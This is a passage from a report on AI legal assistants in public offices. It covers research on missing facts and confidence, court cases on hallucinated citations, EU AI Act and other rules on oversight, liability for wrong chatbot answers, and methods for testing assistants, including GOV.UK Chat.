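Suppliers have since replaced the models used in the Colorado test. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on consultations based on 432 Chinese civil judgments. Each case had a complete version and a version without the facts central to the dispute. The prompt told the models to ask a question if they needed to and otherwise to predict the outcome.

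Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling the two versions apart, scoring 0.72, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.5. The prompt favoured asking too much over deciding too early, so the trade-off remained for the newer models too.

Recognising that something is missing is also easier than asking for the right thing. When the researchers required Claude Opus 5 to ask a question, in about 26% of the incomplete cases it asked nothing useful in two attempts.

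Asking questions that fail to recover the missing facts can make a model's predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models' predictions matched the courts' decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 without asking anything, 0.56 after questions that recovered the missing facts, and 0.39 after questions that did not. An assistant that replies "more information is needed" therefore has to name the right information.

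In a pilot without such a prompt, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 explicitly said that facts were missing in only 4% to 7% of incomplete consultations. In another 27% to 35%, they explained how their advice would change with the missing fact, which may be just as useful to an officer. The consultations in both tests imitated what clients write, and civil disputes differ from benefit claims.

Sometimes the legal source itself is missing, for example because the search did not find it. Demir simulated this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Language models had to choose from a list the ruling that each passage cited, and in 1,670 items the correct ruling was not on the list. Six models picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those items, although "none of these" was an option. They were mostly small, inexpensive models set to do little reasoning, so a leading model might do better.

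Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one picked a wrong ruling in only 30% of the items with no correct option, but it unnecessarily withheld an answer in 26% of the items that had one. Combining two models was more promising. Accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when a decision model agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but raised the share sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

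### Does stated confidence help?

An office could instead have the assistant rate its confidence in each answer and pass low-rated answers to a person. This works only if the assistant gives lower ratings to wrong answers than to correct ones.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer tools on 60 problems in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in four cases (6.7%), Perplexity in nine (15%) and Meta AI in 19 (31.7%). Perplexity made these confident errors even though it searches the web before answering. The prompt told the tools to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

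ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 leading models using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and one given with 50% confidence costs 0.25. The most accurate model did not have the most reliable confidence, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guesses.

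An assistant's stated confidence can still be somewhat informative. In a pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence, which averaged 91% when the model chose a ruling although none was correct. Yet rejecting answers below 90% confidence reduced these errors about as much as a check by a decision model. An office would need test questions with known answers to find a suitable threshold for its own assistant.

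How the office asks may also matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. It may therefore help to present a draft as someone else's when asking a model to check it, though the study did not test legal assistants.

### When the law itself is unclear

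SPEC looks for missing facts, so it can overlook a rule that has more than one reading. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) gives an example from section 121 of the United States tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. If a married couple only partly qualifies, the wording supports either a joint limit of $500,000 or two individual limits totalling $375,000. If the couple supplied every fact, an assistant that checked only for missing facts would go on to choose one figure. Afane and colleagues treat this ambiguity as a separate problem.

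None of the studies described here directly compares how well models detect unclear law and missing facts. Unclear law is probably harder to detect, because a guide can list the facts a claim needs, but nobody has a full list of the points a statute leaves open. People also disagree about where those points are. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), the models' main error was treating a conclusion as established when the text left it open, and the human annotators also disagreed mostly about whether a conclusion was established or open. In the pay-cut case, for example, two officials might disagree about whether quitting within a week shows that the worker did not accept the new terms.

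Disagreement between models can be a useful warning. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether responses complied with rules written for AI systems. On two broadly worded rules, they failed to agree in more than 85% of scenarios. Agreement is less informative, because several models may agree on a point that would divide a group of officials. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement between people than between models.

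Sometimes the sources do not address the situation. *AI Always Has an Answer* describes how Éducaloi, a Quebec legal information organisation, tested an assistant limited to Éducaloi's published content. In one example, someone asks whether they can bring a service pony into a courthouse, but the texts mention service animals and not ponies. An assistant might reason that a pony can be a service animal and must therefore be allowed in. That sounds logical, but a pony raises problems of space and safety that a dog does not, and the rule may have unwritten conditions. More facts about the pony would not settle what the rule means. The assistant should say that the texts do not cover ponies, so that the person can check with the courthouse.

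## What does the law require of a public body that uses one?

An officer has to establish the facts and apply the right rule whether or not her AI legal assistant warns her that something is missing. Most of her duties come from general administrative law, the rules courts use to judge whether an official has decided properly. These duties are older than AI and apply in the same way whether she took her view of the law from the assistant, a colleague or a textbook. Some governments have added rules about AI itself, but these cover fewer tools, and in the European Union the most important ones do not apply until December 2027.

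### Duties that apply to any decision

The details differ between countries, but four duties are common:

- The official whom the law authorises must actually make the decision.
- She must consider the relevant facts and leave out irrelevant ones.
- She must give reasons that explain the result.
- She must let the person affected respond before she decides.

Suppose the file in the Colorado pay-cut case does not show whether the worker objected, but the assistant writes that he never did, and the officer refuses the claim for that reason. If she signs without forming her own view, she has in effect left the decision to the software. Nobody asked the worker whether he objected, so she has not considered the question and has no evidence for her reason. He has also had no chance to say that he complained to his manager the same day.

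A court reviewing a point of law usually examines whether the official got the law right. The source of her mistake rarely matters, so her good faith would not prevent the court from overturning the decision.

The clearest judgments come from India, where courts have set aside tax decisions that cited non-existent cases. Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the Bombay High Court's judgment in *KMG Wires*. The tax office had raised a company's income from the Rs 31 million it declared to Rs 279 million, and it had failed in three of the four duties:

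- **Facts.** The office rejected some purchases because the supplier had supposedly not answered its enquiry. The supplier had replied 19 days before the order, with about 100 pages of supporting documents.
- **Reasons.** For a much larger addition, concerning loans from directors, the officer relied on three judgments that do not exist.
- **Hearing.** The officer never showed the company how he had calculated that addition, or warned it that he was considering one.

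The court quashed the assessment. It ordered a new notice, a personal hearing and at least seven days' warning of any judgment the officer meant to rely on.

The role of AI in this case is uncertain. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) described the judgments as AI-generated, but the court made no such finding. The court said the tax office had to show where the judgments came from, and warned officials to cross-check AI results before using them. The officer may have overlooked the supplier's reply for reasons unrelated to AI, although an AI summary that left out a document could cause the same breach.

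In *Faiz Enterprises*, which the Gujarat High Court decided in August 2026, the officer admitted using AI. According to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026), he was on probation and apologised for citing judgments that did not exist or were irrelevant. The state's tax administration then instructed officers to check any judgment or provision that an AI tool finds against a primary official source. If the tool paraphrases a ruling, they must find and reproduce the original paragraph, and they must confirm that the ruling is still good law. The court ordered officers to follow these instructions and said that a violation would be contempt of court.

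That rule is strong for the authorities an assistant cites but weaker for provisions the assistant failed to find, because the officer has no citation to check.

*Delhi HC Sets Aside CIT(A) Order for Relying on Hallucinated Judicial Citations* (Kanoi, 2026) summarises a case in which a senior tax official took six citations from his inspector without checking them. None of the judgments existed. The official blamed his workload, but the Delhi High Court held that an order based on a non-existent judgment is a nullity. It added that an authority may rest a decision on its own reading of the statute and need not cite a precedent for every conclusion. An officer who cannot verify an assistant's citation can therefore leave it out, provided her own reasoning supports the result.

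In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), software used a template to produce a letter that appeared to tell a taxpayer that the tax office would waive interest if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had reached a conclusion about the interest. The tax office could therefore still claim it.

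The Indian cases provide little evidence of how often AI leads officials into error, because they concern fabricated citations, which the other side can expose by looking them up. When an assistant leaves out an exception, there is no false citation to find, so a court may never learn that AI was involved. A party who wins also tends to get a new decision, which may be no better than the first. In *KMG Wires*, the court expressed no view on whether the company owed the tax.

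### When the EU AI Act treats an assistant as high-risk

The main duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its provider, usually the supplier, intends it for a use listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples. They are a consultation draft, and ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that they are not legally binding.

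Three entries matter most for AI legal assistants:

- **Benefits.** This entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Unemployment, housing and sickness benefits are all included.
- **Asylum and migration.** This covers systems that help an authority examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints.
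- **Justice.** This covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. An ordinary administrative office falls outside it, and so does a competition authority, even though it makes formal decisions. A complaints board or ombudsman may fall within the parallel rule for alternative dispute resolution if its outcomes have legal effects.

Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

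- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching documents.

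The last condition is the one most likely to fit an assistant that does research for staff. In the Commission's view, a task is preparatory if it supplies general information that supports the official's own assessment. A system that recommends an outcome or evaluates the case is doing more than preparing. The Commission's examples put the line roughly here:

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft |
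|---|---|
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits | High-risk |
| Gives references to the relevant provisions and internal guidelines | Possibly exempt as preparatory |
| Tells a case handler a fact from the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Transcribes, translates or neutrally summarises an asylum interview | Exempt |
| Links an asylum seeker's statements to the legal rules | Not exempt |
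| Answers asylum applicants' common questions and guides them to forms | Not on the list |
| Suggests to a judge how precedents apply to the facts of a case | High-risk |

In the pay-cut example, an officer who asks which rule governs unreasonable pay cuts is using the tool for preparation. If she enters the wages, the dates and the employer's reason and asks whether the worker qualifies, she wants it to evaluate his claim. Many assistants could answer both questions, but the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, not on each question. In its discussion of asylum, the Commission also writes that an assistant that steers the eligibility analysis is not exempt as a whole just because some of its functions are harmless.

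It is harder to classify an assistant that explains a rule in its own words but is not given the facts of a claim. The Commission's example of a preparatory tool provides references, not explanations. Its guidance on courts treats summaries of published decisions as a narrow task, but treats resolving an ambiguity as going beyond retrieval. An explanation that picks one reading of an unclear statute without saying so could therefore fall into either category. The final guidelines would be more useful to offices if they addressed this example directly.

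The Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed, and that a provider cannot obtain the exemption merely by requiring someone to review the output. The provider assesses for itself whether the exemption applies, but must interpret it narrowly and cannot use it if the system profiles people, for example by predicting their behaviour or reliability.

Under Article 25, an office becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. Setting up a general chatbot to answer questions about individual benefit claims could have this effect. The original supplier would normally have to help with documentation and testing, but not if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An office should therefore read the supplier's terms before configuring the system.

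The list is exhaustive, and no entry obviously covers the Cypriot land consolidation questions that Demetriou tested, although wrong answers could affect property rights. Routine tax assessments also appear to be outside it, so the errors in the Indian cases would probably not have involved a high-risk system in Europe. Tools that answer the public's general questions are often outside it, even though no official reviews their answers. Article 50 places a much lighter duty on their providers, who must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI.

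### What Articles 14 and 26 require, and from when

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which sets these dates:

- **2 December 2027:** the duties apply to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for benefits, asylum and justice.
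- **2 August 2028:** they apply to high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under other EU legislation.
- **2 August 2030:** this is the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in service when the duties began to apply.

An office that launches a high-risk assistant before December 2027 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply. It loses the extra time if the system's design changes significantly after the duties begin to apply. The amended article does not state whether replacing the language model counts as such a change. Since suppliers replace models often, an office that plans around the 2030 date risks having to comply sooner.

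The Omnibus did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
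- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For an AI legal assistant, correct interpretation is probably the most demanding of these. An officer cannot correctly interpret a confidently worded paragraph unless the tool shows which passages it found, how old they are, and which legal requirements it has not checked. A stop button is easier to supply, but it does not help an officer who sees no reason to press it.

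Article 26 applies to the deployer, the Act's term for the body that uses the system. The body must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That duty could arguably cover a document collection that the body maintains but has allowed to go out of date. The body must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority.

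Under Article 26, a public authority also may not use a high-risk system that should be registered in the EU database but is not. It must tell people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them, and inform staff before introducing one at work. Deployers must also keep the system's logs. Under Article 27, public bodies must usually assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system, and the Omnibus now lets them refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating the work. The separate duty to support staff's AI literacy applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

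These duties cover much of what an office needs to be ready, including trained reviewers with real authority, records and monitoring. But neither article sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Nor does either require a written rule on who settles a doubtful reading of the law, so an office could appoint a competent reviewer and still give her nobody to ask. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft deals only with classification and that guidance on compliance is to follow.

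### The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

Federal bodies in the United States and Canada have binding instructions. The American instructions are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Canada's are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has been in force since 2019 and revised several times. The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, is non-binding guidance. Governments can change all three documents without passing a law, so an office should check the current text.

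| Instrument | Does it bind? | Does it reach a tool that only advises staff? | What oversight does it demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 | Yes, for most federal agencies | Its strictest rules do if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect, for example on rights or access to services | Testing and an impact assessment before use, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight, and a route to review or appeal |
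| Canada's Directive | Yes, for most federal departments | Yes, if the tool assists an official's judgment in an administrative decision | An impact assessment, with duties that rise over four levels; at the top two, a person makes the final decision |
| UK AI Playbook | No | Yes, it covers government use of AI generally | Meaningful human control at the right stages, with people validating high-risk decisions that AI influences |

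Under the American memorandum, much depends on the words "principal basis". An agency might argue that an assistant's answer was only one of several things the officer considered. That argument is weak if her refusal rests on a single sentence from the tool, as in the pay-cut example. The memorandum applies its high-impact rules whether or not a person oversees the decision, but it allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive individual requirements with written reasons.

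The Canadian definition is broader because it covers technology that assists human judgment as well as technology that replaces it. It clearly covers a tool that assesses a particular client's application. It is less certain to cover a tool that only explains the rules to staff, much as in the EU. The requirement that a person make the final decision adds little for an AI legal assistant, which by definition leaves the decision to an official.

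The Playbook deals more directly with chatbots for the public. It accepts that nobody can review every answer as a chatbot gives it, and expects human control at other points, such as testing before launch. But a department does not break the law merely by ignoring this advice. The Home Office confirmed that it had no standard operating procedure for Asylum Policy Search, which did not in itself show a breach of any binding AI rule. A claimant would have to rely on general administrative law, for example by showing that the caseworker had overlooked relevant evidence.

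None of these instruments binds every public office in its country. The federal memorandum does not cover state bodies such as Colorado's labour department, and Canada's Directive does not apply to provinces. General administrative law and any local rules matter more for these offices.

### Who bears the loss from a wrong official answer?

The best-known case on chatbots, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, concerns a private company. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before travelling. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site. A Canadian small claims tribunal rejected both arguments and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.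 The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have trusted one part of the airline's website more than another.

The decision is not a binding precedent for higher courts, and it does not apply straightforwardly to public bodies. A company can choose to honour a discount it did not intend to offer, but a public body usually cannot pay a benefit that the statute does not allow, even if its own staff said it would.

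In the United States, a citizen who relies on wrong official advice can bear the whole loss. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy employee had asked a personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The staff gave him the limit from a rule that Congress had already changed. He relied on it, earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because courts cannot order payments from the Treasury that no statute authorises. An AI assistant searching an outdated guide could make the same mistake as the staff.

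German social law can offer more protection. Its courts have developed a claim that puts a person in the position they would have been in if the authority had advised them correctly. The claim succeeds only where the authority could lawfully produce that result, for instance by treating a late application as if it had arrived on time. It would not entitle a person to a benefit for which they never qualified.

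English law lies somewhere in between. A person can sometimes hold an authority to what it said, but the statement generally has to be clear and unqualified, and a court will not normally require the authority to exceed its powers. A claim for damages is also possible in some circumstances, though courts are cautious about finding that a public body owed the person a duty of care. A citizen who acts on a wrong answer from an official chatbot therefore has no guarantee of compensation in any of these systems. I know of no

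 reported judgment that settles the point for a government chatbot.

A disclaimer can weaken such a claim. If the authority warns users that answers may be wrong and links to the official page, as GOV.UK Chat does, it can argue that its statement was qualified and that the user should have checked. But according to Mondaq, a disclaimer is only one fact among several. It carries less weight if the organisation puts the chatbot inside a user's official account, lets it give unqualified answers about the user's affairs, and makes human help hard to reach.

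A disclaimer also has no effect on whether a later decision is lawful. If an officer refuses a claim because of a wrong answer from the assistant, the claimant can challenge the refusal whatever warning came with the answer. The warning may count against the office, since it shows the office knew the answers needed checking.

A warning about accuracy also doesn't help when a chatbot fails to pass on a message. Mondaq gives the example of a customer who types "I dispute this transaction" and gets a polite reply, while the department that handles disputes never hears of it. A benefit claimant might type "I want to appeal" a week before the deadline. Whether that counts as an appeal depends on the law and the channel, so the office should decide before launch how to treat such messages and send them to a person.

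### Do advisory tools escape the rules on automated decisions?

An office whose assistant only advises could argue, with some legal support, that rules written for automated decisions do not apply to it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not normally apply if an official considers the case and signs the decision. The distinction also makes practical sense, because a search tool that finds the right regulation should not need the same controls as software that stops someone's benefit.

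The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A German credit agency calculated scores, and lenders decided whether to grant loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. An AI legal assistant that assesses a named person's claim could raise the same issue, although no judgment has established that the court's reasoning applies to such assistants. An answer about the general rule that contains no personal data resembles the *SCHUFA* case much less.

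The newer AI rules depend less on whether a person makes the final decision. The AI Act's entry on benefits covers tools that evaluate eligibility on behalf of a human decision-maker, and the American and Canadian instruments both cover some tools that only assist. General administrative law applies to the decision regardless.

Advice can also settle the outcome in practice. The Gujarat officer and the senior official in the Delhi High Court case both had the authority to reject the citations, but neither checked them. If officers had accepted every finding of ineligibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made in the incomplete Colorado cases, they would have signed refusals of 94 workers' claims before anyone had established the decisive facts.

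## How should an office test the assistant and check its answers?

The researchers detected the unsupported findings against 94 Colorado workers because they knew in advance which cases lacked a decisive fact. An office can learn as much about its own assistant by testing it before launch on a set of questions with approved answers. Officers will still have to check individual answers after launch, because even a good test result leaves some errors undetected.

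### Building the test set

Test questions should come from the office's own work, such as emails, call notes, lost appeals and the points that junior staff take to senior colleagues. Staff should remove personal details but otherwise leave each question as it is, even where it is vague or leaves out facts, because tidied questions would be easier than the ones the assistant will get in practice.

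Experts then write the right response to each question before they see the assistant's output, so that a fluent answer can't influence them. The Government Digital Service keeps pairs of questions and "ideal answers" for GOV.UK Chat, and a separate set that shows whether the software recognises what kind of request it has received. A legal test set needs more detail for each question:

- the provision that governs it, and the date of the version used;
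- the points a good answer must contain, including exceptions;
- its difficulty, for which Demetriou's four levels would serve;
- what a wrong answer could cost the person;
- whether the right response is a conclusion, "facts missing" or "unclear".

Examples from earlier sections could produce entries like these:

| Question | Right response | What the marker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| A worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25, and the file mentions no objection. Is he eligible? | Facts missing | A question about the objection, and no conclusion |
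| The same case, but the file shows that he accepted the new pay in writing. | Not eligible | The rule that acceptance defeats the claim |
| How much profit on a home can a married couple exempt if they only partly qualify? | Unclear | Both readings, $500,000 jointly or $375,000 in two separate limits |
| May I bring a service pony into the courthouse? | Not covered by the sources | A referral to the courthouse |

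The two pay-cut entries belong together. An assistant that always asked for more information would pass the first and fail the second.

Markers also need to distinguish a claim that fails from one that can't yet be decided because facts are missing. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, built this distinction into software that drafted rulings on Polish public procurement. An unfounded allegation leads to dismissal, while missing facts normally lead to a request for more information.

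The office should withhold part of the test set from developers until the final test. Developers adjust the prompt and the search until scores improve on the questions they can see, and some of that improvement may not carry over to new questions. Karp and colleagues tried several set-ups on 249 multiple-choice questions from past examinations. The best result was 88.4%, from GPT-4.1 with an elaborate retrieval system. On the 50 questions of the new examination, the same combination scored 74%. A simpler retrieval system, which the team tried afterwards, scored 78%. The new questions may have been harder, but that would not explain why the elaborate system no longer did best.

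### What 90 out of 100 can mean

A test set is a sample of the questions an office will receive, so the assistant's score on it is only an estimate of its true accuracy. The table shows how far the true accuracy could plausibly be from a score of 90%. The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in about 95 of every 100 samples.

| Test result | Plausible true accuracy |
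|---|---|
| 45 correct out of 50 | 79–96% |
| 90 correct out of 100 | 83–94% |
| 450 correct out of 500 | 87–92% |

A perfect test score also does not rule out errors in later answers. An assistant that answers 3% of all questions wrongly still has a nearly 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 in a row right. A test with no errors in 100 questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions, so an office needs about 300 questions without a harmful error to show that such errors occur in no more than about 1% of answers.

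These calculations assume a random sample of the office's questions. They do not apply to types of question missing from the sample, or to next year's questions if the law changes.

An average can also hide failure on rare, hard questions. Suppose that 90 of the 100 questions are routine and ten are hard. An assistant that gets 88 routine and two hard questions right scores 90%, and so does one that gets 81 routine and nine hard questions right. The first would be dangerous in an appeals unit. But ten questions are too few to measure its accuracy on hard questions precisely, since two correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy of about 6% to 51%.

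The remedy is to include many more hard questions than their share of the office's work, and to report the results for each group separately. If the office also wants an overall figure, it can weight each group's result by that group's share of real questions, as in the earlier comparison of an enquiry desk with an appeals unit.

Suppose 5% of questions are hard, and the assistant gets 45% of those and 97% of routine questions right. Nearly half of all its errors are then on the hard questions, even though its overall accuracy of 94.4% sounds acceptable.

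### Marking the answers

At least two experts should mark a shared sample of answers without seeing each other's marks. When they disagree, the office should find out why. One of them may have overlooked an exception, or the question may belong under "unclear", in which case the error is in the test set, not the assistant.

Markers should count harmful errors, meaning those that could make someone lose money or a right, or miss a deadline, separately instead of including them in an average with half marks. For example, two assistants might each give ten faulty answers out of 100. One withholds ten answers it could have given, which wastes some of the officers' time, while the other tells ten eligible people that they do not qualify, and some of them may never apply. The office should decide before the test how many harmful errors it will accept, since it is tempting to relax the limit after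 seeing the results.

The office should also run each question several times. If an assistant gets a question wrong in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of exposing the problem, five runs have about a 41% chance, and ten runs about 65%. Some runs should use different wording, as different officers would. Under a strict standard, the assistant passes a question only if it is right every time. Twenty questions asked five times each still count as a sample of 20 when the office calculates its margin of error. Repeat testing after launch uses the same questions, plus new ones.

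### When a model marks another model's answers

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model mark the answers, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Karp and colleagues tested this practice on the examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. Candidates take a multiple-choice test and then write a ruling on a set of facts. The Chamber's support office wanted to know how much AI could help its adjudicators.

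Three models took the examination, whose questions the researchers had not seen. The official committee marked their rulings, and GPT-4o then marked the same rulings using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Ruling written by | Committee, out of 100 | GPT-4o, out of 100 | Committee on use of legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o on use of legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
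| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three rulings and GPT-4o would have passed them. GPT-4o's marks spanned only five points, while the committee's spanned 29. GPT-4o gave the rulings nearly full marks for their use of the law, although they cited articles that did not exist or did not apply. The polished style also misled the committee members, who at first thought the rulings were legally sound and found the faults only on closer reading, so human markers need time to read closely.

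The test covered one grader, one prompt and three rulings, and suppliers have since released much stronger models than GPT-4o. A ruling is also harder to assess than a short answer about a deadline. The result is a good reason to check an automatic grader before trusting it, but it does not show that all such graders fail.

Other evidence is more favourable. Karp and colleagues cite G-Eval, in which a model completes a structured marking form, and which matched human ratings substantially better than earlier automatic measures but favoured text written by other models. In the Polish project, GPT-4.1 was 98.6% accurate on average at extracting yes-or-no facts from 101 procurement cases, such as whether a notice had gone to the right body. Checking whether an answer gives a 14-day deadline is probably more like that task than like judging a legal argument.

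Automatic graders can also be too harsh. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), a developer's account of testing a chatbot, reports that the grader marked down good answers, apparently because they differed in length from the reference answers.

A grader can agree with experts on most answers and still miss the faulty ones. If experts reject ten answers out of 100, a grader that accepts everything still agrees with them on 90. A more useful measure is the share of expert-rejected answers that the grader also rejects. With only ten rejected answers, a score of nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate of about 60% to 98%, so the office should add more faulty answers to this check, including some it writes itself.

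An office can reasonably use automatic grading to compare versions of an assistant during development, provided that the grading checks for specific points and experts have measured how many faulty answers it misses. Experts should still mark the answers to hard and high-consequence questions, and all answers in the final test used to decide whether to launch. The Government Digital Service divides the work similarly, using automatic grading to develop the components of GOV.UK Chat and people to produce the performance estimates it gives to others.

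### MÖVE and the choice of model

A published benchmark can help an office decide which models to test. Dalerci and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, developed the MÖVE benchmark because they had seen public bodies choose models based on media coverage or the supplier's nationality. They compared 39 models on ten German-language datasets.

Three of the criteria concern performance in summarising documents, answering questions and extracting topics. The others concern governance and cover hallucination, energy use, the supplier's transparency, and political positions and constitutional values. No model came first on every criterion, and a model's size was a poor guide to its quality. An office that mainly needs summaries might therefore choose a different model from an office that mainly needs answers to questions.

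The researchers kept some of their datasets private because a model may have seen published test questions during training. They combined several kinds of scoring, including word overlap, similarity of meaning and grading by language models, because each has weaknesses. For example, an answer that replaces "may" with "must" shares almost every word with the correct sentence but states a different rule. Dalerci and colleagues also examined the benchmark, including its statistical precision, the reliability of its automatic graders and the effect of changing the prompts.

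MÖVE compares language models, not complete assistants. It cannot show whether an office's search finds the right regulation, whether its document collection is current, or how the model handles local exceptions. An office can use MÖVE to shorten its list of candidate models, but then has to choose between them using its own test set.

### GOV.UK Chat: 90% accurate, and then the tax questions

The British government tested its chatbot for much longer than most offices could. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype in July 2023 and assessed later versions on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability. Each change had to improve the chatbot on at least one criterion without making it worse on the others.

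The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and reviewers scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that fell within the chatbot's scope.

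Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the remaining 10% of answers dealt with only part of the question, and others were false. An incomplete answer can do just as much damage as a false one.

The Service did not state how many answers the 90% is based on. If it came from the 1,338 reviewed questions, sampling error would be under two percentage points either way. It matters more whether the 90% covers all the questions within the chatbot's scope or only the 88% of them that it answered. In the second case, about 79% of in-scope questions received a fully accurate answer. The announcement also gave a single figure for all topics, so a reader could not tell whether the chatbot did worse on tax questions than on passport questions, and it did not report harmful errors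 separately.

The chatbot became available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, announced the official launch on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and she reported that the chatbot had performed as well as in the recent pilot. If it had answered every question and 10% of the answers were faulty, it would have given about 1,500 faulty answers in seven weeks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* promised "clear and reliable answers" and suggested that the chatbot could handle up to half of callers' questions.

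Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, put his own questions to the chatbot, and The Times published them. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports two of the answers. Neidle asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot said he would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. The scheme does have a limit, and Parallel Parliament's *Childcare* (2025) reproduces a Treasury answer confirming it as £100,000 in "adjusted net income" for each parent individually.

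The conclusion may have been right, since the scheme excludes people with incomes above £100,000 and the rise would have brought Neidle's salary to exactly that figure. But the reason given was false, and a parent who relied on it when accepting the next pay rise could lose the support. A marker who checked only for the word "eligible" might have passed the answer.

Neidle also asked whether he had to declare and pay tax on two MacBooks he had sold on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot replied that this depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this "stupid" because a MacBook is not subject to that tax. The chatbot had left the user to answer the legal question, as though it were a missing fact about his case.

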